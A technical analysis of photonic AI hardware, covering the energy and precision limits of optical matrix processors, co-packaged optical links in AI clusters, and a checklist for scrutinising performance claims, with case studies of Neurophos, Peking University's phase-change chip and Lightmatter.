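Photons don't stay where they are put, and no convenient optical memory exists from which a processor could read the same data again and again. A modulator or a ring can hold a weight, but the rest of the model, the inputs and the intermediate results sit in electronic memory. One photonic chip planned for 2028 comes with 768 gigabytes of HBM, according to Peddie, in *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?*

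Light is also poorly suited to computing nonlinear functions, meaning functions whose output is not proportional to the input. Neural networks need these functions between layers, because otherwise a layer that multiplies by W₁ followed by one that multiplies by W₂ is equivalent to a single layer that multiplies by W₂W₁. Beams of light normally pass through each other unchanged, which helps with parallel work but means that one beam can't easily control another. Some crystals respond nonlinearly. In one case, the output has twice the frequency of the input and an amplitude proportional to the square of the input's amplitude. But the effect is weak, and the next stage may not work with light of the new frequency.

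Researchers have built optical versions of common neural-network functions. *All-optical computing with beyond 100-GHz clock rates* (2025) cites one of ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. According to McMahon, the remaining task is to make such components reliably and in quantity, and to chain many stages without losing the signal. For now, a language model's activation functions, normalisation, attention indexing and control logic stay electronic, according to *LightCode* (Tomich, Zhong and Englund, 2025).

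Precision is also limited. McMahon says it is difficult to get beyond 10 effective bits in any analog computer. Tomich and colleagues put the practical figure for photonics at about 6, and cite experiments that lost up to 15% in accuracy without correction for the hardware's flaws. Higher figures in the literature often refer to something other than the precision of the output. Farmakidis and colleagues report 9-bit precision for one microring chip, but that is how finely its operators could set a weight, which does not guarantee 9-bit precision in the output.

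Six or seven bits may be enough to run a model. In *Optical Transformers*, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023) simulated a small language model with 8-bit weights and found that it lost almost no quality with inputs of about 5 bits and outputs of 7 bits. Cutting the outputs to 5 bits clearly reduced quality. McMahon argues for low precision in inference and explicitly excludes training.

Optical components are large because a structure that guides light can't be much smaller than the light's wavelength. McMahon gives densities of about a million photonic components per square centimetre, against 10 billion transistors. This comparison overstates the disadvantage, since heat prevents a modern processor from switching more than a few per cent of its transistors at once, and one optical component can serve many wavelengths. But at one weight per pixel, Llama 3's 70 billion weights would still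 fill 7,000 modulators of 10 million pixels each.

Data passes from electronics to light and back at every layer. A digital chip reads the inputs from memory, a converter turns them into voltages, and a modulator encodes the voltages in light. After the optical multiplication, a detector and an amplifier turn the light back into a voltage, another converter digitises it, and a digital circuit applies the nonlinear function and stores the result for the next layer.

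### The energy of one MAC

Whether the optical step is worth all this conversion depends mostly on the size of the matrix. In one pass, an N × N processor converts N inputs and N outputs and performs N² MACs. If E_in and E_out are the energies of one conversion in each direction, conversions add N(E_in + E_out)/N² to each MAC, which simplifies to (E_in + E_out)/N. Loading the matrix takes N² times the energy of loading one weight, E_w. If the processor then uses each weight R times, it performs RN² MACs before the next load, so loading adds E_w/R. With the laser's energy per MAC, the total is:

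E_MAC = (E_in + E_out)/N + E_laser + E_w/R

Hamerly and colleagues derive the same relation for their design, with the batch size (the number of inputs processed together) in place of R.

Suppose every conversion and every weight load takes 1 picojoule, or 1,000 femtojoules, and ignore the laser for the moment.

| Matrix size N | Conversions alone (fJ per MAC) | Total at R = 1 | Total at R = 100 | Total at R = 10,000 |
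|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 31 | 1,031 | 41 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,002 | 12 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.3 |

The first column shows the advantage of photonic computing. A digital chip uses about the same energy per MAC at any matrix size, while a photonic chip spreads the energy of its conversions over more MACs as the matrix grows. In the R = 1 column, this advantage disappears at every size, because a weight used only once adds 1,000 femtojoules.

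One picojoule is an optimistic assumption for fast converters. The component figures that Anderson and colleagues collected come to about 12 picojoules for an input and 8 for an output, including memory access. At those energies, conversions take about 320 femtojoules per MAC at N = 64 and 20 at N = 1,000. The introduction to *LightCode* gives a much lower figure of 25–80 femtojoules per sample for a pair of 8-bit converters, but its own simulation uses 10 picojoules for an input and 3.17 for an output. The lower figure looks like the energy of a single conversion step. Anderson and colleagues multiply 24.8 femtojoules, which is close to the bottom of that range, by the 128 steps in a 7-bit reading to get 3.17 picojoules. With this method, each extra bit doubles the energy.

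The comparison depends just as much on the choice of digital hardware. A 16-bit MAC at 7 nanometres takes 590 femtojoules, but a photonic processor accurate to only six or seven bits should be compared with low-precision digital arithmetic. Tomich and colleagues assume 70 femtojoules per MAC for a GPU. By that figure, a 64 × 64 photonic processor with realistic converters uses far more energy per MAC than the GPU, while a 1,000 × 1,000 one uses about a third as much. McMahon thinks an N × N processor probably needs N above 10,000 before optics gains a real advantage in speed or energy.

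Anderson and colleagues are far more optimistic about large models. They estimate a 140-fold energy advantage for a model with 530 billion weights and more than 8,000-fold for a hypothetical one with 4 quadrillion. But they compare their design with an older GPU that uses 300 femtojoules per MAC, and they assume that the processor loads its weights once and keeps them permanently. Their chart also includes a hypothetical next-generation GPU that uses 10 femtojoules per MAC, which would reduce the 140-fold advantage to about fivefold.

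The formula also leaves out the energy needed to hold the weights in place, which is tiny for a liquid-crystal panel but may not be for heated rings or phase shifters. If each weight needed 1 milliwatt of heating and the chip took in a billion vectors per second, holding the weights would add 1,000 femtojoules to every MAC, as much as reloading them for every vector. An energy claim that covers only the light and the converters can leave this out.

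### Photon noise

With ordinary laser light, the laser term cannot fall below a minimum set by shot noise, the random variation in how many photons reach a detector in a given time. If the average is n photons, the typical variation is √n, so a reading based on 10,000 photons is accurate to about 1%. Telling apart 2^b levels takes roughly 4^b photons, so each extra bit of precision needs four times as much light.

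An 8-bit output needs about 66,000 photons, or 8.4 femtojoules at the infrared wavelength that telecoms equipment uses. All the products in a sum share those photons, so with N = 1,000 the minimum is only 0.008 femtojoules per MAC. At 16 bits the minimum would be 550 femtojoules per MAC. Photon noise therefore hardly matters at low precision, but would cancel the whole energy advantage at high precision.

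Hamerly and colleagues simulated how little light a network could use before it started making mistakes. On handwritten digits, a network with inner layers of 1,000 units needed between half a photon and one photon per MAC. A fraction of a photon per MAC is enough because the detector only has to read the total, which was 500 to 1,000 photons. Across all their tests, the limit was between 0.05 and 5 attojoules per MAC (an attojoule is a thousandth of a femtojoule). The low end of that range is below the 3 attojoules that they calculate as the thermodynamic minimum for a digital MAC. This is possible because that minimum applies to operations that erase information, and interference doesn't erase any.

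Language models need more light than digit recognition does. In simulations by Anderson and colleagues, the smallest model (width 192) needed about 1,500 photons per MAC to match an 8-bit digital version. That is 288,000 photons per output, several hundred times as many as for recognizing digits. The total per output stayed roughly constant or fell as the models grew, so the energy per MAC shrank roughly in inverse proportion to width, as the theory predicts.

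In the modest physical experiment behind this, the team shone light from the screen of a 2016 Google phone through a modulator onto a camera and ran about 10,000 sampled sums from each of several parts of a model. They used plenty of light and averaged repeated runs, so the experiment measured the hardware's systematic errors and left photon noise to the simulation. It supports the claim that a language model tolerates optical errors but provides much less evidence about energy use.

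In practice, the converters limit a photonic processor long before the photons do. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the laser uses 2.7% of the energy in their design, while the converters and amplifiers use 67%. Dividing their total energy by the number of optical MACs gives about 11 femtojoules per MAC, and the conversions use roughly 15 picojoules for an input and an output together. That conversion figure is close to the 20 picojoules derived from the component figures of Anderson and colleagues, and far above the 2 picojoules in the round-number example.

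### Generating text one token at a time

Only R in the formula depends on what the user is doing. When a model reads a prompt of 4,000 tokens, it uses each weight 4,000 times, so a 1-picojoule load adds only 0.25 femtojoules per MAC. Tomich and colleagues simulated only this stage and found energy savings of up to 50%. However, moving the work to the photonic unit did not make it faster, and their simulation leaves out noise, drift and calibration.

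Each token of an answer needs its own weight load, so R is 1 for a single user. Loading each 16-bit weight from HBM takes the 87,500 femtojoules given earlier, whether the processor is photonic or a GPU. At N = 1,000, the photonic processor would use about 88,500 femtojoules per MAC in total, compared with 88,090 for the digital chip. The optical multiplication uses almost no energy, but this makes no useful difference to the total.

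When 180 conversations are processed together, R rises to 180 and the energy used to load weights falls to about 6 femtojoules per MAC. Slow modulators need a much higher R, because of the time each reload takes rather than the energy. A single 10-million-pixel modulator would need 7,000 reloads to work through Llama 3 once. At a millisecond per reload, that would take 7 seconds per token, while a Rubin GPU can read the weights in 6.4 milliseconds. A machine with 7,000 of these modulators could instead hold the whole model and never reload it, so R would have no limit, even for one user.

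The arrangement of processing elements also affects the number of weight reads. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) compares layouts of 1,024 elements running a small image-recognition network. Changing a 32 × 32 grid into a single line raised weight reads from 282 million to more than a billion.

Attention, the step that compares each new token with all the earlier ones, would be difficult even for a machine that held every weight. It multiplies stored results from the conversation by other results from the conversation, so there is no fixed matrix to leave in place. *PRISM* (2026) proposes using light for a narrower task, a parallel search that selects which blocks of the stored text to read.

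Bagchi and colleagues try to turn attention into a computation that suits optical hardware. A model normally stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each layer. Their design instead stores the single vector from which the layer computed both, and recomputes the key and value optically each time. The weights for that step are fixed, so every earlier token reuses them, and a conversation of 32,000 tokens gives an R of 32,000 even with one user. This would be too slow on a GPU, which for a model the size of GPT-3 would need 121 nanoseconds to recompute what it can read from memory in about 3.

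In their model of the hardware, attention runs 1.92 to 1.99 times as fast as on an ideal GPU with the same memory speed, close to the maximum of 2 possible from halving the stored data. A whole layer of the largest model they tested runs only 1.18 times as fast, because the GPU still does the rest. The gain also depends on using an older kind of language model that keeps separate keys and values for each attention head. Llama 3 shares keys and values between heads, so it stores only 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. Storing the vector they are computed from, which has 8,192 numbers, would quadruple the memory traffic.

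## What optical links change in AI clusters

AI data centre operators already buy optical links in large numbers, but not yet photonic processors. The links only carry digital data, so precision and matrix size don't matter when assessing them. An analyst needs to know a link's reach, data rate and energy use per bit.

### How a link works

Data leaves a processor over hundreds of slow electrical connections, at about 4 gigabits per second each. A circuit at the chip's edge, the SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser), merges them into a few fast lanes, which run at 200 gigabits per second in current equipment. A laser supplies a steady beam, and a modulator, often a microring, varies its brightness to follow the electrical signal. With four levels of brightness, each pulse carries two bits, so a 200-gigabit lane needs about 100 billion pulses per second. The light travels along a glass fibre, or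 along a waveguide if it stays on a chip. At the far end, a photodetector and an amplifier turn the light back into an electrical signal, and a second SerDes splits it back into slow connections.

Fibre's main advantage is that it carries signals farther than copper. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) puts the loss in the fibre most such links use at under 0.3 decibels per kilometre, so at least 93% of the light survives each kilometre. A copper cable without amplifiers reaches about one metre at 200 gigabits per second.

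### Moving the optics closer to the chip

In most data centres the optical parts sit in a pluggable transceiver, a removable module that fits into a socket on the front of a switch (the box that routes data between machines). The socket is 15 to 30 centimetres from the switch chip (Patel, Nishball and Xie, *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, 2026). A fast signal can lose 22 decibels, or more than 99% of its power, on the way to the socket (NVIDIA, *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*). The transceiver then needs a digital signal processor to repair the signal, which takes a lot of energy. Linear pluggable optics leave out that processor and rely more on the SerDes, the switch chip's circuits for sending and receiving fast signals, to compensate for the loss.

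Co-packaged optics put the modulators and detectors in a small optical engine on the same package as the switch chip. Signal loss falls to about 4 decibels, so about 40% of the signal's power arrives and the signal needs no repair. The lasers stay outside the package so that technicians can replace them. One NVIDIA switch has 18 removable laser modules that feed eight ports each, according to the cloud company Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*. Near-packaged optics are a compromise that puts the engine close to the chip but not on the same package.

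*Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) is the second of two papers that estimate the energy of the whole link, including the SerDes.

| Type of link | Kohli and Teissier (pJ per bit) | Bernadskiy and colleagues (pJ per bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Copper cable, about 1 metre | 5 | about 5 |
| Pluggable transceiver | 13.5 | 21 |
| Linear pluggable | 10 | 13 |
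| Co-packaged | 8 | 12 |

Neither team has much reason to flatter the co-packaged products now on sale. Bernadskiy and colleagues work for Lightmatter, which sells a more tightly stacked alternative, and Kohli and Teissier argue for a different type of laser. NVIDIA's figures look better but seem to cover only the optics. It gives 25 watts per port for pluggable transceivers and 5 watts for co-packaged optics, or 15.6 and 3.1 picojoules per bit for a port of 1.6 terabits per second. Meta, which buys such equipment, reported 18.8 picojoules per bit for a pluggable transceiver and 6.8 for the optics in a Broadcom switch. Meta's saving of about two thirds is safer to assume than the four fifths that NVIDIA advertises.

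Co-packaged optics still use more energy than a short copper cable on both whole-link estimates. This helps explain why NVIDIA puts the optics in the switches between racks and keeps copper inside the rack.

### Switching with mirrors

An ordinary switch turns incoming light into an electrical signal, reads the address on each packet of data and sends it on. An optical circuit switch instead uses tiny movable mirrors to steer the light from one fibre into another, as SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* explains. Because it doesn't convert the light or read packets, it adds almost no delay and works at whatever data rate the light carries. But it can't route individual packets, and each connection stays the same until the operator moves the mirrors.

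Google uses these switches to join cubes of 64 AI chips. Its Ironwood generation combines 144 cubes into a pod of 9,216 chips. In its eighth generation, the version for running models joins up to 1,024 active chips through optical circuit switches (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). A message needs at most seven hops between chips, compared with 16 in the older grid layout. An operator can divide a pod into smaller machines, or recombine them, by changing software settings. The number of chips that work as one machine may therefore change from week to week without any sign that a visitor could see.

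### What has reached data centres

In October 2025, Broadcom announced a co-packaged switch with a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second (Broadcom, 2025). It has 16 optical engines of 6.4 terabits per second each. NVIDIA's largest co-packaged switch handles 409.6 terabits per second through 512 ports. Both firms use COUPE, a technology from the chip maker TSMC that stacks an electronic chip on a photonic one.

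Switches with co-packaged optics are only now entering volume production. In July 2026, the analyst firm TrendForce found that NVIDIA was shipping its newest co-packaged switch to selected partners and Broadcom was still making limited shipments of an older 51.2-terabit model, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. NVIDIA announced full production in August and named CoreWeave, Lambda, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as its first customers. Lambda has connected more than 10,000 GB300 GPUs with co-packaged switches. Their optics run at a median of 36°C, compared with 51°C for pluggable modules, according to ServerNews' *Lambda развернула CPO-коммутаторы NVIDIA Quantum-X*.

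### The power that links draw in a large cluster

Patel and colleagues estimate the effect of co-packaging on a cluster of 200,000 GB300 GPUs with three layers of switches. The computing equipment draws 435 megawatts. The network uses 9% of that, or about 39 megawatts, including 17 for pluggable transceivers. Co-packaging cuts transceiver power by 84%. Some transceivers remain in a separate network that links the cluster to the outside. The switches draw 23% more power because they now contain optics. In the table, "switches" covers everything in the network except the transceivers.

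| Power (megawatts) | Pluggable | Co-packaged |
|---|---|---|
| Transceivers | 17 | 3 |
| Switches | 22 | 27 |
| Whole network | 39 | 30 |
| Whole cluster | 435 | 426 |

The saving is 9 megawatts, or 2% of the total, which is enough to power about 4,200 more GPUs and their share of the other equipment.

Co-packaged switches can save more power if their extra ports make a layer of switches unnecessary. A network with L layers of k-port switches can connect up to 2(k/2)^L GPUs, so two layers can connect 8,192 GPUs with 128-port switches and 131,072 with 512-port switches. This cluster is too large for two layers of either, but Patel and colleagues estimate a saving of 4% of total power where two layers are enough.

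Suppliers' claims sound larger because they use a different baseline. Lambda calculates that co-packaging frees 658 kilowatts in a cluster of 10,368 GPUs, enough for 470 more, but this counts only the 1.4 kilowatts each GPU draws. The 200,000-GPU cluster draws 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, including the supporting equipment, and at that rate the same power would run about 300 more GPUs, or 3%. A chart in *Co-Packaged Silicon Photonics Switches for Gigawatt AI Factories* (Shainer, 2025), an NVIDIA presentation, shows about three times as many GPUs at the same power, but it counts only the power of the optics. The change is negligible for governance because a site that draws 426 megawatts is as easy to find as one that draws 435.

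### More chips in one machine

The effect on cluster size matters more. AI chips are grouped into pods, and a slower network connects the pods. Within a pod, every chip can exchange data with the others very quickly. An NVIDIA Blackwell GPU can send 7.2 terabits per second within its pod but only 0.8 outside it. Copper wiring limits a pod to one or two racks, and NVIDIA's current pods have 72 GPUs. NVIDIA designed a 256-GPU pod with optical links in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

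Huawei accepted those drawbacks in its CloudMatrix 384, which joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks with 6,912 optical transceivers, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). Each chip has about a third of the performance of an NVIDIA Blackwell, but the pod has more than five times as many chips as NVIDIA's 72-GPU pod. It reaches 300 petaflops at 16 bits, almost double the NVIDIA pod's performance, and draws 4.1 times the power. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had already deployed more than 1,000 of these pods, as reported in TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The pods achieve this performance without co-packaging, since their transceivers are linear pluggables.

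Optical links can therefore partly make up for weaker chips, if the owner has enough chips and electricity. Huawei presents its pods as a way to meet demand with the manufacturing processes available in mainland China. A rule that rates each chip separately doesn't account for this gain unless it also limits the speed of the links. But somebody still has to make all 384 chips, and Patel and colleagues found that Huawei relied heavily on foreign wafers and memory for them. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed also still gives the right upper limit on the machine's performance, since better links only bring its real performance closer to that limit.

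Larger pods are partly a projection. Huawei's Atlas 950 can join up to 8,192 processors. Huawei says this generation is in large-scale commercial use, but *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives no typical size. For the next generation, Huawei announced 15,488 processors in 2025. A year later it described near-packaged optics that could connect up to 4,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026). Bernadskiy and colleagues expect Lightmatter's optics to make training 2.7 times as fast, but this estimate comes from Lightmatter's own model of a system it hopes to sell.

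### Memory at a distance

Chips in a pod can already use memory beside another processor, though each chip still has its own memory next to it. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes memory that all the processors in the pod share, with circuits on each chip that copy data in and out.

Moving that memory to another rack would be much harder. A Rubin GPU can read its HBM at 22 terabytes (176 terabits) per second, about 12 times the 14.4 terabits per second that it can exchange with the rest of its pod. At 8 picojoules per bit, co-packaged links would need 1,400 watts to carry that traffic, as much as a GB300 GPU draws. Distant memory is better suited to data that a chip needs only occasionally, such as the stored results of a paused conversation. A processor that keeps its main memory elsewhere is still a projection, so for now optical links don't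 end chip makers' dependence on HBM.

### Training across several buildings

Fibre has linked data centres for decades, and co-packaging adds little to its range. About half the light still arrives after 10 kilometres, but the delay matters more. Light takes about 50 microseconds to travel that far, while chips in a pod reach each other in 0.1 to 0.25 microseconds. A developer therefore can't sensibly split a pod between towns, but can train a copy of the model at each site and combine the weight changes after every step. One link running at 1.6 terabits per second could carry a full set of 16-bit changes for Llama 3's 70 billion weights in 0.7 seconds.

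NVIDIA has tested the communication part of this. Between two data centres 10 kilometres apart, its equipment combined data up to 1.9 times as fast as ordinary Ethernet, the standard networking technology. Shainer attributes the gain to better traffic control, not to new optics. Google advertises the ability to connect more than a million of its chips in one training cluster, which can span several data centres according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. Neither account describes a training run of that size.

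If a developer divided the 435-megawatt cluster among ten sites, each site would still be large enough to detect. Each would draw over 40 megawatts, well above the 25-megawatt supercomputer that Sastry and colleagues use as an example of detectable compute. Officials could more easily overlook that the ten sites were training one model, especially if they assessed each building separately.

### Too few links

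Suppliers can't currently make enough of these components. *AI is photonics' killer app* (IO+, 2026) reports on PIC Summit Europe, an industry conference held in November 2026. Johan Feenstra, chief executive of the chip maker SMART Photonics, said there that lasers alone should grow by about 50% a year, and that supply limits this growth more than demand does. His company is helping to build a factory in Eindhoven, but the building isn't due until 2027, and the first customer batches until 2028. René Jonker of Soitec, which makes the wafers that photonic chips are built on, warned that demonstrating a device once is very different from making millions. STMicroelectronics told the conference that it already ships photonic chips in volume, with Amazon's cloud business as its main customer.

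Customers are acting as if the shortage is real, though suppliers have an interest in talking it up. NVIDIA invested $2 billion in each of the laser makers Lumentum and Coherent and secured rights to future capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*. Lumentum's chief executive said in October that the company's optical products were sold out until early 2029 and that new capacity takes three to five years to build, according to Asianet Newsable's *LITE, COHR, AAOI, POET Rise Overnight*.

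Co-packaging eases the shortage of lasers, because NVIDIA's design needs two for every 1.6 terabits per second instead of eight. However, it requires advanced packaging and optical engines that TrendForce expects to be scarce too. It also concentrates supply, because NVIDIA's and Broadcom's co-packaged switches both depend on TSMC, whereas many firms sell pluggable transceivers. This concentration might give governments some influence over the newest links, but less over China, which makes its own networking equipment and has built its largest pods with pluggable optics.

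## How to check a performance claim

Claims about new processors are harder to compare than claims about optical links. When a developer reports that its chip is 10 or 500 times as fast as a GPU, the speeds for the chip and the GPU may come from different kinds of test, different bit lengths or different amounts of equipment.

### Six checks, in order

The list starts with the checks most likely to make the later ones pointless.

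1. Find out whether the developer measured the result or simulated it. Many developers measure a small device and calculate what a large one would do, which tends to leave out the extra loss, heat and calibration. The word "projected" gives this away, and so does a demonstration far smaller than the advertised product. For example, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, fitted a photonic processor into a standard server rack, but it has only nine inputs and three outputs, or 27 weights. Large firms publish projections too. NVIDIA labels its comparison of a B200 server with an older model "Projected performance subject to change".

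2. List the parts that the power figure covers, and look for the converters, the memory and the host processor. In the design by Bagchi and colleagues, where the laser uses 2.7% of the energy, a figure for the light alone would be 37 times too low. The safest figure is what the whole machine draws at the wall socket.

3. Compare speeds at the same bit length. The GPUs in IBM's best-known comparison with NorthPole used 16-bit intermediate values while NorthPole used 4-bit ones, as Kashif and colleagues note. For an analog chip, the number to ask for is the precision of the output. *LightIN*, a paper on a reconfigurable photonic chip, reports 6.22 bits and 1.875 picojoules per MAC. That is about three times the energy of a 16-bit digital MAC at 7 nanometres, for much less precision.

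4. Ask which task the chip ran and how many inputs it processed at once. A large batch makes a slow but highly parallel chip look good, and a batch of one favours a chip that responds quickly. A peak speed with no task attached is only an upper limit. Despite its "projected" label, NVIDIA's B200 comparison is a good model here, because it gives the prompt length (32,768 tokens), the answer length (1,028), the wait for the first token (5 seconds) and the time for each later one (50 milliseconds).

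5. Check the age and settings of the comparison chip. One setting that often causes trouble is sparsity, a mode that doubles a GPU's listed speed by skipping weights that the developer has set to zero. xpu.pub's *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution* gives an NVIDIA system of 72 GPUs 720 petaflops at 4 bits and 360 at 16 bits. NVIDIA's ratings for each GPU are 10 petaflops at 4 bits and 2.5 at 16 bits without sparsity, which would make 720 and 180. The 16-bit figure therefore seems to include sparsity and the 4-bit figure doesn't.

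6. Find out how much accuracy the chip lost. Two chips can both calculate in 4 bits and make very different errors. NVIDIA's 4-bit format gives every block of 16 numbers its own scale, and NVIDIA reports that accuracy is often within about 1% of an 8-bit format. A plain 4-bit format has no such scale and makes larger errors. It also matters whether the developer had to retrain the model for the chip, since a customer would have to do the same.

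### Neurophos

Neurophos, a start-up in Austin, Texas, is designing a photonic processor called the Tulkas T100, which holds its weights in a metasurface. The company projects that the chip will run at 470 petaOPS (470 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) at 4-bit precision while drawing 1 to 2 kilowatts. Jacobs writes in *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power* that this would be roughly ten times the speed of an NVIDIA Rubin GPU at similar power.

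The claim fails the first check because the T100 doesn't exist yet. Neurophos has received test silicon made with a standard chip process and is building a proof-of-concept chip to test its density and power figures. It doesn't expect to ship the T100 before 2028.

Its rating has also changed. In October 2025 the company claimed 234 petaOPS, according to TechRadar's *US startup set to test new CPU*. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'ya optik rakip* gives 235 petaOPS at 675 watts. The planned server is rated at 2,000 petaflops across eight modules, or 250 per module.

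The claimed speeds can be checked against the peak speed of the optical core, a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 weights running at 56 gigahertz. That peak is 2 × 1,024² × 56 billion, or 117 petaOPS. The 235 figure is twice that, and the 470 figure is four times that. The T100 has a dual-reticle design, meaning that it covers about twice the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, so it may have room for two cores. That would explain one doubling, but the other would need a further source of parallelism, which the company would have to identify. ServerNews reports that the chip will have a single core, in which case both doublings would need another explanation.

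The power target will also be hard to meet. Jacobs reports that most of the chip's energy goes into converting signals between electronics and light. At 470 petaOPS, a 1,000-wide core needs about 235 trillion pairs of input and output conversions per second. At the 15 picojoules per pair in the design by Bagchi and colleagues, those conversions alone would draw 3.5 kilowatts. Reading the T100's memory at its full rate of 20 terabytes per second would draw about 1 kilowatt more, based on the estimates for HBM4. Converters for 4-bit numbers should use less energy, so the chip could still meet the target, but only a power measurement of the whole chip can confirm that it does.

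The third check reverses the result. ServerNews gives the T100's speed at 16 bits as 400 trillion operations per second, which is 1/1,175 of its speed at 4 bits. Rubin's speed falls by a factor of only 12.5. The T100 would therefore be nine times as fast as Rubin at 4 bits but a tenth as fast at 16 bits.

The speed-up also depends on the task. With 4-bit weights, the T100's memory can deliver 40 trillion weights per second, so the chip would have to use each weight for about 5,900 tokens to keep its optical core busy. Rubin needs about 570. When generating an answer for a single user, the two chips would run at about the same speed, since their memories are about equally fast. Neurophos seems to accept this, as it plans to use the T100 mainly for reading prompts and to pair a rack of 256 T100s with a rack of NVIDIA GPUs that would generate the text.

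The choice of GPU matters just as much. Compared with NVIDIA's B200, which is from the generation before Rubin and performs 9 petaflops at 4 bits, the T100 would be 52 times as fast instead of nine. Neither figure supports Neurophos's earlier promise, reported by TechRadar, that one chip would do the work of 100 GPUs on 1% of the energy. Neurophos's ratings also don't show how accurately a language model would run at 4 bits on an analog core, so the sixth check can't be done.

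### Peking University's phase-change chip

The 40-nanometre phase-change chip from Peking University is a better-supported case, because the team built and tested it. The results appeared in *Science* in July 2026. The chip reconstructs the folded surface of a brain from a scan by moving a surface in many small steps. A small neural network works out the direction of each step, and a solver picks the length. If the estimated error is above a set tolerance, the solver tries a shorter step. The chip stores a trial length as the conductance of a memory cell and lets the cell's natural drift adjust it, which avoids a long series of digital calculations.

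The team reported speeds between 50.38 and 478.18 times that of an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Maier points out that these ratios combine the chip's measured delay with a simulation of the rest of the system.

The tolerance explains the wide range of speed-ups. Maier gives times of 1.8 to 21 seconds for the GPU and 3.8 to 426 milliseconds for the chip. Dividing the GPU's time by the chip's gives about 474 for the shortest times and 49 for the longest, close to the ends of the published range. So the 478-fold speed-up seems to belong to the loosest tolerance, 10⁻¹, and the 50-fold one to the tightest, 10⁻⁷. Chik reported that the chip takes less than half a second, "making it 50 to 478 times faster", but half a second is roughly the time at the tightest tolerance, where the speed-up is 50.

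Tolerance matters for the accuracy check. Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) reports that the reconstructed surfaces did well on two standard measures of the distance between surfaces, but doesn't give the tolerance used. A surgeon who needed the tightest setting would get the smaller speed-up. The title also overstates the result. The chip takes 2.12 milliseconds for one iteration at the tightest tolerance, and the team's target for modelling the brain in real time was 10 milliseconds.

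The A100 dates from 2020 and is three generations older than Rubin. A newer GPU would probably narrow the gap, though perhaps not by much. The neural network's matrices range from 32 × 32 to 128 × 128, which is far too small to use a GPU fully. The GPU therefore probably spends most of its time starting small jobs and choosing step lengths. If so, the comparison mainly shows that a GPU is poorly suited to this task.

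Compared with specialised digital accelerators, a fairer baseline, the chip was 3.8 to 36 times as fast and used 12 to 25 times less power. Peking University gives no power comparison with the GPU. A weaker baseline would have produced a larger headline figure. FreeSurfer, a brain-imaging program, took about 12,000 seconds on 16 conventional processor cores, 28,000 times as long as the chip at its tightest tolerance. Maier also found a 5,089-fold speed-up that appears in the journal's editorial summary but not in the paper's abstract.

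Reports of the chip's size show how a figure for part of a device can be mistaken for a figure for the whole. According to the university, the memory arrays occupy 0.28 square millimetres. *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世* (刁, 2026) gives the same figure for the arrays and lists the converters and pulse generators separately. Maier includes those circuits in the 0.28 square millimetres, apparently by mistake.

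### Lightmatter's photonic processor

Lightmatter's photonic processor, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025, does much better on the first two checks because it is a working device and the company gives its total power. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* reports 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. Dividing by the total of 79.6 watts gives 0.82 trillion operations per second per watt.

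| Hardware | Bit length | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Power (watts) | Speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter processor | 16, with shared scales | 65.5 | 79.6 | 0.82 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 16 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 8 | 4,500 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| Site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs | 16 | 160 million | 100 million | 1.6 |
| Neurophos T100 (projected) | 16 | 400 | 1,000–2,000 | 0.2–0.4 |

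At 16 bits, the B200 does 2.7 times as much work per watt as Lightmatter's processor and is 34 times as fast. Even a complete Rubin site, which powers much more than its GPUs, does about twice as much work per watt as the photonic package alone. The package also needs a server, with two Intel host processors for up to eight photonic ones. All these speeds are theoretical peaks. The title of Dumé (2025), *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, is therefore hard to defend if "perform" refers to speed or energy.

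It is unclear whether Lightmatter counted each MAC as one operation or two. Dumé reports that the processor has four cores of 128 × 128 weights, so one pass of light performs 65,536 MACs. A speed of 65.5 trillion operations per second would fit a billion passes per second if each MAC counts as one operation, or half a billion if each counts as two. If Lightmatter counted one, the usual convention of counting two would double its efficiency to 1.65 trillion operations per second per watt, which is still lower than the B200's.

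The total also shows why component estimates should be checked against a real machine. For a matrix 128 wide, conversions at 20 picojoules per pair should take about 0.16 picojoules per MAC. Lightmatter's processor uses 1.2 or 2.4, depending on how the company counted, which is 8 to 16 times as much. Much of the difference probably comes from the surrounding electronics. The package has 50 billion transistors for about a million photonic components, and dedicated circuits keep each of those components stable as the temperature changes.

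The processor's main achievement is its accuracy. It ran ResNet (an image-recognition network), BERT (an early language model) and a program that plays Atari games without retraining them, and the results were close to those of 32-bit digital hardware. Earlier photonic demonstrations had mostly used simplified tasks.

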